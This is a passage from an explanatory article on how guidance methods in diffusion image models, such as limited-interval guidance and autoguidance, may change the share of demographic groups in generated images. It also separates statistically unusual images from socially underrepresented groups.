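In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed a simpler change, which is to apply guidance only in a limited interval of noise levels and leave it off at the noisiest steps. If the stage-by-stage analysis of Jin and colleagues is right, this should help preserve a minority's share as long as the interval begins after the choice between groups has largely settled. Guidance that begins earlier can still pull runs towards the majority.

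Autoguidance, which Karras and colleagues also introduced in 2024, replaces the unconditional branch with a weaker model that receives the same prompt. Its effect on a group's share depends on how the two models differ. If the main model shows 30 per cent women for "a lawyer" and the unconditional branch shows 50 per cent, then by the log-odds formula, guidance at w = 3 would lower the share to 7 per cent. With a weaker model that shows 35 per cent in place of the unconditional branch, the share would fall only to 21 per cent. If the weaker model exaggerates the skew and shows 25 per cent, guidance would raise the share to 41 per cent. The starting shares in these examples are invented, and the formula tends to overstate the size of the change. The main tests of both limited-interval guidance and autoguidance used image-quality measures on ImageNet, not counts of demographic groups.

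### From unusual images to social groups

An unusual image is different from an image of someone in a small group. Suppose a training set has 500 pictures of male lawyers, nearly all in the same pose and suit, and 500 of female lawyers in many different settings. The women's pictures lie further apart, so a density measure would mark them as unusual even though women make up half of the lawyers. If the set instead had only 20 women, all from one photo shoot, their pictures would sit close together and the measure might not mark them as unusual.

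A search for unusual images also does not specifically favor groups that society underrepresents. Men make up about 42 per cent of CelebA, so if faces differed only by gender, men would count as more unusual than women under the minority score, and minority guidance would increase their share. The method also has no target share at which to stop, so it could turn a shortage of a group into an excess.

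Scarcity in the training data poorly explains why pictures of professions show too few women, because Stable Diffusion reliably draws women when the prompt asks for them. In this respect, a picture of a female engineer is more like the picture of a dog seen from below, which is unusual for its prompt, than like a picture of a mountain bluebird, which belongs to a rare category.

Smaller groups may face both problems. One way to tell the problems apart is to name the group in the prompt. Accurate and varied pictures would suggest that the model has learned the group but leaves it out by default, while poor or nearly identical ones would suggest too few training images. The census comparison by Mucher and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because its prompts never named a race.
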